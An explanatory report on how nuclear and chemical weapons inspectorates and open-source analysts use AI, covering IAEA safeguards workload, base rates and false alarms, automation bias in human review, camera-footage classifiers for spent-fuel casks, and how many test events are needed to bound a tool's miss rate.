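# Using AI safely in arms control verification and nonproliferation analysis

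## What verification bodies and independent analysts do

Arms control verification means checking whether states keep their promises about weapons. Nearly every state has given up chemical weapons by treaty, most have agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the United States and Russia have at various times agreed to cap their missiles and warheads. International organisations do much of the checking. They send inspectors, install cameras, analyse samples and read the reports that states must submit. Independent analysts in universities, think tanks and newsrooms also look for evidence of whether states are complying, using satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

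Both groups now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, mostly the reading, sorting and examining of material that takes up an analyst's day. This use is delicate because analysts need to know a good deal about how weapons programmes work, and some of that knowledge would also help someone run one.

### Who checks what

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, has the widest task. Its checks are called safeguards. Madden (2026), who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, describes them in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear weapons. Several treaties oblige their member states without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists the Non-Proliferation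 Treaty (NPT), the treaties that set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT voluntarily accept safeguards at selected facilities.

In the European Union, a second inspectorate, meaning a body with a legal mandate to verify, does much of the same work. The European Commission runs Euratom safeguards under a 1957 treaty. Its inspectors deal directly with the companies that hold nuclear material and check that it is used as declared. The Commission can penalise companies that break the rules. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency that inspects both countries.

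The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It monitored states as they destroyed their declared stockpiles until July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of them. It still inspects commercial chemical plants, because many substances with military uses also have ordinary ones, and it investigates allegations of chemical weapons use.

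The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions but cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. In the meantime, a preparatory body for the treaty's organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, operates a worldwide network of stations that record ground tremors, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases. It passes the data and its own analysis to member states, which decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

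Treaties between the United States and Russia had no international inspectorate. The two countries exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, notified each other of changes, hosted each other's inspectors, and monitored each other with their own satellites. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026.

Independent groups do open-source analysis, which uses legally available information such as commercial satellite images, trade records, videos and publications. They have no right to enter a site, take samples or demand answers, but they can publish their findings immediately and study countries that keep inspectors out. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and Georgia Tech notes that outside knowledge of its weapons programme has since come only from satellite images, airborne radioactive traces and seismic data. In the best-known case of outsiders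 reporting a site before inspectors visited it, an exiled Iranian opposition group announced in August 2002 that Iran was building a nuclear site near Natanz. That December, a Washington think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, published satellite images of the site, and IAEA officials first visited in February 2003.

A state's declaration, its formal report to an inspectorate about its materials, sites and activities, is usually confidential. So an independent analyst who finds a suspicious building often cannot know whether the state has already told the IAEA about it.

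### Correct and complete

Verifying a declaration involves two separate questions. Is what the state declared correct? And is it complete, or has the state left something out?

Checking that a state's declaration is correct is closer to auditing. The state sends accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors visit to count items, measure them and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what has happened to the material since the last check. Plants that handle material as loose powder, liquid or gas are harder to check because no measurement is exact and the accounts never balance perfectly. At these plants, staff compare the state's figures with the IAEA's own measurements and analyse the differences statistically, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*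 (2025).

The IAEA has no such ledger for checking completeness, meaning whether a state has declared everything it should. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed regular IAEA inspections, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The main legal response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement dating from 1997, under which a state reports more about its nuclear activities and opens more places to inspectors. To look for undeclared activity, the IAEA compares a state's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, and outside information such as commercial satellite imagery, trade data and other open sources. A team of staff for each state assesses all of this together.

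The IAEA's yearly conclusions keep the two questions apart. The IAEA's summary of its Safeguards Statement for 2024 covers 190 states:

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
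| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, with agreements on specific items | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states under the NPT | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Outdated version of an arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | None |

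The IAEA calls the finding in the first row the "broader conclusion", and it is the only one that covers whether a state's declarations are complete. For the 92 states in the next two rows, the IAEA vouched only for what the state had declared.

The results for 2025 were much the same, with the large exception of Iran. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) gives 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 whose evaluation was still under way. It also records that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, adds that this material included Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could not reach the material,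 so even the auditing question went unanswered, and better software would have made little difference.

The distinction matters for AI because the two checks involve different kinds of data. Checking correctness yields orderly records, such as pictures from a fixed camera in a known room or tables in a known format. Developers can compare a tool's output with what an inspector found in the same footage. Checking completeness is an open-ended search through material collected for other purposes, so developers have no list of correct answers to test a tool against.

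### Workload and the turn to AI

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The 2024 statement put the number of facilities and other locations at over 1,300.

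The IAEA's safeguards staff is small by comparison. According to the IAEA *Bulletin*, the safeguards department had around 870 people a few years ago, about 275 of them inspectors who regularly travelled to sites. The IAEA recorded 14,302 days of verification in the field in 2023. If those 275 inspectors had done all of it, each would have spent about 52 days on site that year, not counting travel, preparation and reports. New inspectors also arrive slowly. The IAEA's six-month introductory course had 11 graduates in the year to June 2025.

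The growth between 2023 and 2025 appears to be in satellite imagery. Purchases of satellite images rose by more than half, from 1,768, while field verifications fell slightly, from 3,136 to just under 3,000, and the number of cameras hardly changed. Two years of data are weak evidence of a trend, and the loss of access in Iran may explain part of the fall in fieldwork. Still, buying images is easier than training inspectors, and someone has to review the images.

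Money is also tight. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, told Madden that the operating environment was more "financially strained" than ever, and when the 2024 statement was published he predicted that "our workload will only keep growing" as more countries turn to nuclear power. In an earlier brochure, from when 136 states had Additional Protocols in force, the IAEA already gave lagging funds as the reason to make more use of new technology. Its recent overhaul of how it plans inspections for each state had to fit within existing resources, and in its 2025 report it names advanced technology and better randomisation of inspections as the key to doing so.

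Efficiency is the main motive for using AI. In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss the technology. Its summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, reports that organisations had so far used AI mostly to automate routine tasks and free people for harder ones, with gains already in sorting open-source information and reviewing surveillance footage. It also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Models have improved greatly since the meeting, which weakens any part of that argument that rested on their abilities. But the summary also lists human control of findings among the special requirements of safeguards, and that requirement does not depend on how good the models are.

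Three types of AI come up repeatedly in this work. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as news articles that may concern a nuclear programme and those that do not. The IAEA uses machine learning to help collect and process open-source items, which an analyst then validates. An image model finds objects or changes in pictures. The IAEA has authorised one for reviewing surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada. A language model is trained on text and can answer questions, translate, summarise and draft. The IAEA has introduced a chatbot that runs offline on its own premises, chiefly for administrative support. These categories increasingly overlap because many current models accept both text and images, and the experts at the Vienna workshop suggested testing such models on surveillance data. They also argued for small, specialised models, which are easier to inspect and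 perform better on some tasks.

### Knowledge that cuts both ways

An analyst needs to know what a prohibited activity looks like to recognise it. For example, a satellite analyst needs to know which buildings, power supplies and security arrangements go with which nuclear process, and a chemical inspector needs to know which substances in a factory's records need closer checking.

For each state, IAEA staff work out the routes by which it could in principle obtain material for a weapon, and how long each would take, so that inspections can concentrate on the shortest and most sensitive routes. To make those estimates consistent, the IAEA asked specialists from 13 countries and the European Commission to help define a model undeclared facility, along with the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run one. The public report explains the model's purpose but leaves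 out its contents, which inspectors need but which would also be useful to a government starting a secret programme.

A safeguards analyst and a would-be proliferator may type nearly the same question into a language model. The model has little besides the wording to distinguish them, so it may refuse both.

Several sets of rules already limit what analysts can do with what they know, starting with secrecy law. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects information about nuclear weapon design and the production of weapons material from the moment the information exists, whoever produced it. Other countries have official-secrets laws, and people who held a security clearance generally stay bound after they leave the job.

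Export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as to equipment. Emailing a controlled document abroad can count as an export, and under American rules, showing it to a foreign national inside the country can too. These controls mostly don't cover published information, which is one reason open-source analysts can do their work. But an analyst who pastes a controlled document into a chatbot on a foreign server may have exported it.

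Inspectorates also have duties of confidentiality, because states and companies would not open their plants to people who might pass on what they saw. The IAEA's governing board approved the present confidentiality regime in 1997, when the Additional Protocol widened the range of information that states provide. Staff classify information by sensitivity, and each person can access only what their work requires. The more highly classified material is kept on systems with no internet connection. The confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Under these rules, an inspector may not send a state's confidential declaration to an online model, however capable the model is. The IAEA's chatbot runs offline for the same reason.

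### Misses, false alarms and base rates

People and machines searching for something rare can miss a relevant event or site, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. How much each error matters in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are relevant.

Suppose analysts cut satellite images of a region into 1,000,000 tiles, 10 of which contain a real site. A tool that finds 95% of real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other tiles would return about 10,000 flags, of which 9 or 10 would be real. At one minute per flag, one person would need about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks, to check them all.

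The tool has saved the analysts from checking some 990,000 tiles. But the chance that a given flag marks a real site is only about one in 1,000, so a flag alone does not make a secret facility likely.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add, on average, half a site. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would shrink the list to about 1,000 flags, roughly one in 100 of them a real site. The analysts could also raise the base rate by searching fewer tiles. If they searched only 10,000 tiles near known industrial areas, and 8 of the 10 sites were there, the original tool would return about 108 flags, 7 or 8 of them real, which they could comfortably check in a day. But they would miss the 2 sites outside the search area, which may be the best hidden.

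Misses are harder to discover than false alarms, because people check the tiles that the tool flags but not the ones it passes over. Spot checks hardly help in this example. On average, the 990,000 unflagged tiles contain half a site, so a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly contain none. The usual remedy is to test the tool on sites that analysts already know, but there are few of these. In a test on 10 known sites, a tool that finds only 74% of such sites in the long run would still find all 10 about one time in twenty.

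## Choosing which tasks to give to AI

When an inspectorate or research group chooses which tasks to give to AI, a tool's accuracy matters less than how much harm a mistake would do and how likely someone is to notice it. A tool that is right 95% of the time may be very useful for ranking news articles but unacceptable for deciding whether a state has broken a treaty.

Most of the work falls into five tasks:

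| Task | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Can a person catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and prioritising articles, images or trade records | Nobody reads an important item | A few minutes of an analyst's time | False alarms easily, misses only by sampling what the tool ranked low |
| Extracting data from forms and scans | A lost entry hides a gap in the accounts | A misread figure creates a gap that doesn't exist | Yes, by comparing the output with the original page |
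| Detecting events or objects in images | An event or site goes unnoticed | A second look, or at worst a wasted inspection | False alarms usually, misses only by searching the whole image or from other evidence |
| Drafting summaries, translations and reports | The text omits a fact or a caveat | The text contains an invented fact | Inventions by checking sources, omissions only by reading the material |
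| Concluding whether a state complies | A violation goes unanswered | A false accusation against a state | Late, if at all, and often only when the state or another government objects |

Sorting is the task where AI mistakes do the least harm, but the low-ranked items still need checking. If analysts can read 200 articles a day and the tool ranks the important one 900th, nobody will read it.

Drafting with AI looks safer than it is because the text reads well. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of published research, describes a system that wrote reports with 96% citation accuracy. At that rate, a report with 50 citations would have two inaccurate ones on average. In another evaluation, no model wrote acceptable reports on who was behind complex cyberattacks. Those tests used models older than today's best, so they probably understate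 current quality. But none of the papers in the review measured whether analysts made better decisions with AI support, and improvements in the models don't supply that evidence.

Misses and false alarms differ most in detection tasks. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States measured the difference in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. They asked people to find a letter T with a centred crossbar among lookalikes, while boxes on the screen marked what a simulated AI tool had identified as the target. Without help, people answered correctly for 79% of images. Even a tool that was right half the time improved their results, and better tools improved them further. But the better the tool, the faster people answered and the fewer of its errors they noticed. They dealt with false alarms fairly well, since they only had to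 look inside the box. To notice a miss, they had to search the whole image, and they often failed to find more than half of the targets the tool had left unmarked.

The Sandia team therefore advises developers to let a tool flag too much rather than too little. This works when there are few images to check. With 1,000 camera images, doubling the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% adds about ten false alarms. In the million-tile satellite search, it adds about 10,000 and finds, on average, at most half a site more.

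Stricter settings have a drawback too. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of which commercial face-recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that had passed the stricter settings. Their results also differed between four algorithms of similar accuracy. If this holds for satellite images, a stricter tool would give analysts fewer false alarms, but the remaining ones would be harder to recognize. A group choosing between two tools should therefore test each one with the analysts who will use it.

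### Small models, general models and invented answers

The experts at the IAEA's January 2025 workshop ruled out AI recommendations on safeguards conclusions, which fall in the last row of the table. They advised starting with a well-defined problem, trying a simple, targeted model on a small scale, and expanding from there rather than waiting for a perfect system.

A small model suits a fixed job because staff can test it thoroughly on that job and run it on modest computers inside a closed network. A large general model that has already learned from text and images can give useful results with very few labelled examples, as the IAEA's summary of the workshop also notes. This matters in safeguards because inspectorates have plenty of ordinary footage but few recorded violations to train on. A general model can also read documents in many languages and take on a new question without retraining.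 But confidentiality rules limit an inspectorate to models it can install on its own machines, which excludes many of the strongest.

A small model suits one camera view, one form or one kind of object, while a general model suits mixed documents and unforeseen questions. Because models change quickly, a group should test both kinds on the same cases and repeat the comparison. The experts recommended that the IAEA build internal benchmarks for satellite imagery, meaning fixed sets of past cases whose answers staff have already settled, to make this comparison under safeguards conditions.

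The experts also told the IAEA to treat invented answers, or hallucinations, as a lasting property of language models. Retrieval-augmented generation is a partial remedy. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which cites them in its answer so that reviewers can check them. But if the collection doesn't contain the answer, the model may still invent one. Later research supports the experts' caution. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that all current generative models make mistakes, whoever developed them.

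Other parts of the workshop summary are out of date. It describes AI as generating patterns from data without reasoning, and lists self-correction as an emerging ability. Today's leading models work through long problems in steps, test intermediate results and correct many of their own errors. Analysts can reasonably give them more extraction and drafting than the workshop's experts had in mind, including a first comparison of two documents. But the Sandia results suggest that people may miss a larger share of a model's fabrications as these become rarer.

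The IAEA has since made AI one of its strategic initiatives. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the IAEA's safeguards department, describes SGAi, a project to identify uses for AI and deploy it under new policies and procedures. The department ranks all the capabilities it wants, including AI, by effectiveness, efficiency, effort relative to impact, the risk of not having them, and urgency. None of these criteria directly covers the damage a tool's errors could do, so the SGAi policies will have to address it.

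### The OPCW group's five principles

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a temporary working group of 15 experts who studied AI throughout 2025. The group derived five guiding principles from the IAEA's use of AI. The principles are advice to the OPCW, and each rules out something that a short-staffed inspectorate might be tempted to do.

Human decision-making means that experts keep final authority. No tool may decide a matter that affects verification, and staff may not approve a record or use a chatbot's text until a person has checked it. Document fidelity means preserving what a state submitted. A tool may not correct an apparent typing error in a declaration, because the state is responsible for what it wrote and the discrepancy may need investigating.

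The accountability principle calls for clear responsibilities and a record of every step that AI assisted. This excludes any process in which nobody can later tell whether a mistake came from the software or the reviewer. Under security and traceability, the OPCW would protect its data, control access and log who used what, so staff could not paste confidential material into an outside company's online model. Transparency means telling member states how the organisation uses AI and what human checks apply, so the OPCW could not adopt even an excellent tool without informing them.

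The group also proposes starting with a closely supervised pilot, comparing results with reference data, and deciding in advance what error rate would trigger a systematic review. An independent research group can adopt most of this advice unchanged. It has no member states to inform, but it can tell readers where it used AI. It can also use online models for material that is already public.

Human decision-making matters most of the five, but it only helps if the person can judge the AI's output. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn that keeping a human in the loop in the command of nuclear weapons may be necessary but insufficient when technology can corrupt the information the human relies on. They add that people who overuse AI tools may lose the skills they need to check those tools.

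### When human review fails

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust automated output too much. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the tool did not flag.

Recent experiments show that wrong advice from AI can mislead professionals. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which NEJM Clinician summarises, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course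 on AI. Those who could consult a chatbot whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose chatbot gave error-free advice. The OPCW group relies heavily on training staff in AI, but this trial suggests that training alone won't prevent such mistakes.

However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In all four that did not, specialists did tasks from their own work, while many of the other nine paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake. The Sandia team likewise found that a small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts looking for cooling towers in photographs did no worse when the tool was wrong than when they had no tool.

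But expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the setting was harsher than ordinary practice. None of these experiments tested serving inspectors on real safeguards material. Inspectors know their usual facilities well, but they would be closer to novices with an unfamiliar type of plant.

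Human review tends to fail in one of three situations: reviewers lack time, they lack independent evidence, or they have got used to agreeing.

Lack of time is the easiest problem to foresee. If properly checking each flag from the million-tile search requires opening a second image and a planning record, and takes five minutes instead of one, the job grows from about four weeks to almost 21. A manager who still allows four weeks will get one-minute checks. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort. Extra material can also use up attention. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) links AI-generated information to overload and less accurate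 forecasts among financial analysts. The signs of rushed checking are approvals that take less time than opening the source would, and corrections that become rarer as the queue grows.

A reviewer without independent evidence can judge only whether the output sounds right. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Asking the tool to explain its output may make this worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The warning sign is a case file in which every supporting note leads back to the tool's own output, or several apparently separate reports rest on the same image.

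An approval rate of 99% may mean that the tool is very good or that reviewers have fallen into a habit of agreeing with it. Supervisors can find out by inserting cases whose answers they already know and counting how many errors reviewers catch. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a related safeguard in quality control for a particle detector. The inspector's queue includes 10% of the images that the software classifies as normal, partly because people who see only flagged images tend to approve every flag. Random samples are of little use for very rare events, so an inspectorate would need to insert known or staged examples and mark them in its records so that no test case ends up in a finding.

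Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. This uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save, so it makes little sense for ranking articles. It is better suited to the few items that may end up in a finding about a state, where reducing the risk of a false accusation is worth an extra hour of an analyst's time.

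## Reviewing surveillance images from nuclear facilities

Cameras record what happens in a nuclear plant between inspections. If the pictures show that nobody has opened a store or moved a container since the last visit, inspectors don't have to measure all the contents again. Cameras also help when inspectors can't get in. The IAEA credits surveillance and other remote equipment with preserving its knowledge of nuclear material in Ukraine, where the war has restricted its access to some facilities. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities through data sent electronically.

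A reviewer mostly looks for large objects in a few places. At a power reactor, the typical event is the movement of a spent fuel cask, the heavy shielded container that carries used fuel from a cooling pond to dry storage. The reviewer notes when a cask arrives or leaves and compares this with what the operator has reported. If the two don't match, the inspectorate has reason to question the operator and check its own seals and measurements, since a picture of a cask doesn't show what is inside.

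According to *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries*, an older paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), only a very small fraction of the thousands of images in a surveillance stream should matter for safeguards. Inspectors still have to find those images, and at some facilities they spent several person-days on average reviewing a single month of video, as Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

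For years, inspectors have used software to narrow down which images they review. It flags changes inside an area of interest, a part of the picture that the reviewer marks out, such as a doorway. This works well for regular processes, but a flagged change may come from a cask, a cleaner or a lamp. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello et al., 2021) describes the program that the IAEA and Euratom developed to replace review software more than two decades old. It plays footage from several cameras in sync, so a reviewer can follow an object from one room to the next, and its designers allowed for adding machine learning.

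### The IAEA's cask detector

The IAEA began with a single kind of object, the cask. The 2021 team that reported the person-days labelled 2,384 images of casks from 23 cameras at five facilities and trained an image model on roughly 1,900 of them. On 475 other images, chosen at random, the model's mean average precision was 92.9%. This measure combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found, across a range of confidence thresholds, so the score doesn't mean that the model missed 7% of the casks.

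The score also measures performance on single images, while inspectors care about events. A model that misses a cask in a third of the images may still catch every transfer, because each transfer appears in many images. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would work with a camera it wasn't trained on.

Running such a model takes time, and inspectors might have to wait for the results. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, proposed processing the images as they reach headquarters. By 2024 the IAEA had built a system that does this. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, describe servers that search incoming images for cask movements at plants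 with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, and pass flagged events to the review software, where an inspector interprets them. They report that in tests the system detected relevant activity far more accurately than motion detection did. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised this kind of review at the seven Canadian facilities and validated it for one facility in Japan.

Inspectors will need answers sooner at some sites than at others. Finland is preparing to bury spent fuel in a deep repository, where inspectors cannot easily go back to check a canister they have doubts about. The IAEA and the European Commission have built a first prototype of a near-real-time system to support verification there.

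### One model for each camera

A cask detector is of little use in a plant that handles fuel in some other form. In *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues (2023) explain that developers can't repeat the IAEA's exercise for every type of facility because the objects and activities differ too much, labelling a large set of images for each would take too much effort, and the images are too sensitive to send to an outside firm. Earlier JRC work had tried to get around the shortage of training images. In *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022) combined pretrained models and artificial images with a small number of real ones, and got promising results in a laboratory.

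This work produced the Next Generation Model Trainer, whose design Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*. Inspectors themselves train a separate model for each camera and area of interest, so a doorway and a pond seen by the same camera each get their own model. Each model gives a yes-or-no classification of whether its area shows relevant activity.

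Every model has two parts. The first is a large vision model, already trained on other images, that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. The second is a small classifier that learns to use these lists to separate relevant pictures from irrelevant ones. Only the classifier needs training for the particular camera, so a modest number of labelled images is enough.

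The next step is to choose which images the inspector labels. If one image in 1,000 shows something relevant, a random sample of 100 will contain no relevant images about nine times in ten. The software therefore uses active learning, which means it picks the images whose labels should improve the classifier most. In many such systems, these are the images the current classifier places closest to the line between relevant and irrelevant. The inspector labels them, the software retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats.

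Label propagation further reduces the inspector's work by copying a label to other images that closely resemble the labelled one. An inspector may need to make only one decision for 40 nearly identical pictures of a parked cask. Any such method copies wrong labels just as easily, so the finished model needs to be tested on footage that was not used to train it.

Inspectors train a model quickly on limited data and then spend much longer testing it, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The 2026 design paper reports on a validation campaign at the inspectorates. Its authors come from the JRC, the IAEA and the Commission's energy department, which houses the Euratom inspectors. Future users therefore took part in the testing, which should make the tests realistic but isn't the same as an evaluation by outsiders.

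The JRC reports that the tool cut the number of events needing focused manual review over six months from 700 to 11, about 98%. At an assumed one minute per event, the review would take 11 minutes instead of nearly 12 hours. Euratom is now introducing the tool in installations across the EU, and the IAEA plans to add it to its review software alongside the cask detector.

This large saving is plausible for a fixed camera in a room where little happens. But it measures only the reduction in workload, and a tool that discarded everything, including any relevant events, would cut the list by 100%. The JRC article states that the tool still spots everything that matters, but it doesn't give the number of relevant events on which that claim is based. Each camera has its own model, so the reduction will also vary between cameras, and 98% is best read as an example of what the tool can achieve.

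### Searching footage with a text prompt

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has taken a different approach. Its tool, which Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) present in *FatCat*, uses multimodal foundation models, which are general models trained on images and text together. These models convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that software can compare. A reviewer can type a description, such as "a forklift next to an open door", and get back the images that match it best.

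Text search doesn't require anyone to label images first, so it is useful for questions that come up after the event. If an operator mentions a repair that inspectors hadn't heard about, a text search could bring up the likely images in a minute or two, while training a classifier to find one repair would be a waste of time. But text search returns the closest matches even if none of them is good, so someone has to decide how far down the list to read.

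The laboratory's team took its toolkit to a training exercise with realistic safeguards imagery. The software processed the images overnight, and on the last day the team presented the results to the participants, who liked the text prompts. The team describes this as a demonstration. It showed that the software can process the images in one night, which matters during a short inspection, and that inspectors may be willing to use such a tool. It didn't measure how many relevant images a prompt finds or misses, or how much time the tool saves. To measure these, the team would need a list of the events in the footage, and reviewers would have to go through the same footage with and without the tool.

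Text search is also harder to test than a per-camera classifier. The classifier always looks for the same thing, so one set of known events can test it, whereas each new wording of a text search needs its own test. Good results for "a cask on a trailer" don't show that a search for "a container near the gate" will work. For routine monthly review of the same doorway, the trained classifier is the better choice, at least until someone has tested text search on the same events.

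### How many events make a test

Suppose inspectors test a tool on footage containing n relevant events they already know about, and it misses none. How high could its true miss rate be?

If the tool misses a share p of all relevant events, and events are independent, the chance that it finds all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any p that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. So if the tool finds all n events, we can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is no higher than about 3/n. For the ten known satellite sites in the first section, the exact limit is 26%, while the approximation gives 30% because n is so small.

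| Known events, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible | Misses per year at that rate, with 20 relevant events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2 |
| 300 | About 1% | 0.2, or one every five years |

After 30 events without a miss, inspectors can say that the tool probably finds at least nine in ten, but not that it finds everything. A tool that misses one event in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time. After 300 events without a miss, inspectors can say that it probably finds at least 99 in 100, which is a much stronger basis for letting software decide which images no one reviews. A single miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

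The events in a test have to be separate. Three hundred images of one cask transfer are one event, and a test that counts them as 300 will look ten times stronger than a test on 30 separate transfers but provide much weaker evidence.

A camera that records ten separate relevant events a year takes three years to record 30 and thirty years to record 300. Pooling ten events from each of thirty cameras also gives 300. If the models detect all of them, that supports a 1% limit on the average miss rate across the cameras, but not on the miss rate for each one. When each camera has its own model, a model that misses one event in five would still detect all ten of its camera's events about one time in ten. Inspectors therefore need both the pooled figure and a judgement about which cameras are most unlike the rest.

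A list of known events can also mislead if it comes from earlier manual reviews. It leaves out whatever those reviewers overlooked, so the test doesn't penalize the tool for missing the same events. Operators' records of cask movements make a better list because they don't depend on anyone watching the footage. Staged movements can cover events that rarely or never happen, as long as the staging is realistic.

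*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), a paper from four US national laboratories, sums up a conference session on how such tests go wrong. The standard method is to set aside a random part of the data and test on it at the end, but when relevant events are rare, that part may not represent them. If developers keep re-running the same test while they adjust the model, information from the test also leaks into the design, and the score rises without the model getting better at its job. The 3/n rule assumes that this hasn't happened. If a model misses one of 300 events and its developers fix the fault, a perfect score on the same 300 no longer supports the 1% limit, so they need to test on new events.

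### When the scene changes

Even a sound test measures a model's performance only under the test's conditions. Anderson and colleagues recommend monitoring a model after deployment because the data it processes can drift from its training data. One method is to track the model's scores. If a classifier used to score nearly every image well above or below its decision threshold and now scores many close to it, something has changed and the classifier may need retraining.

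Camera views in a nuclear facility often change because workers put up scaffolding, replace lamps or park new equipment in the background. The number of events the model flags may then jump, which reviewers will notice at once, or drop, which looks the same as a month with little activity. The most useful check is to compare the flags with the operator's reported movements. If a reported transfer has no flag, either the report or the model is wrong, and either error deserves attention.

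When someone knocks or remounts a camera, the area of interest stays in the same part of the picture, but the doorway moves to another part. Software can catch this by comparing fixed features, such as a pillar or the edge of a pond, with a reference image. The earlier validation no longer holds for that camera after such a change, and inspectors should repeat it.

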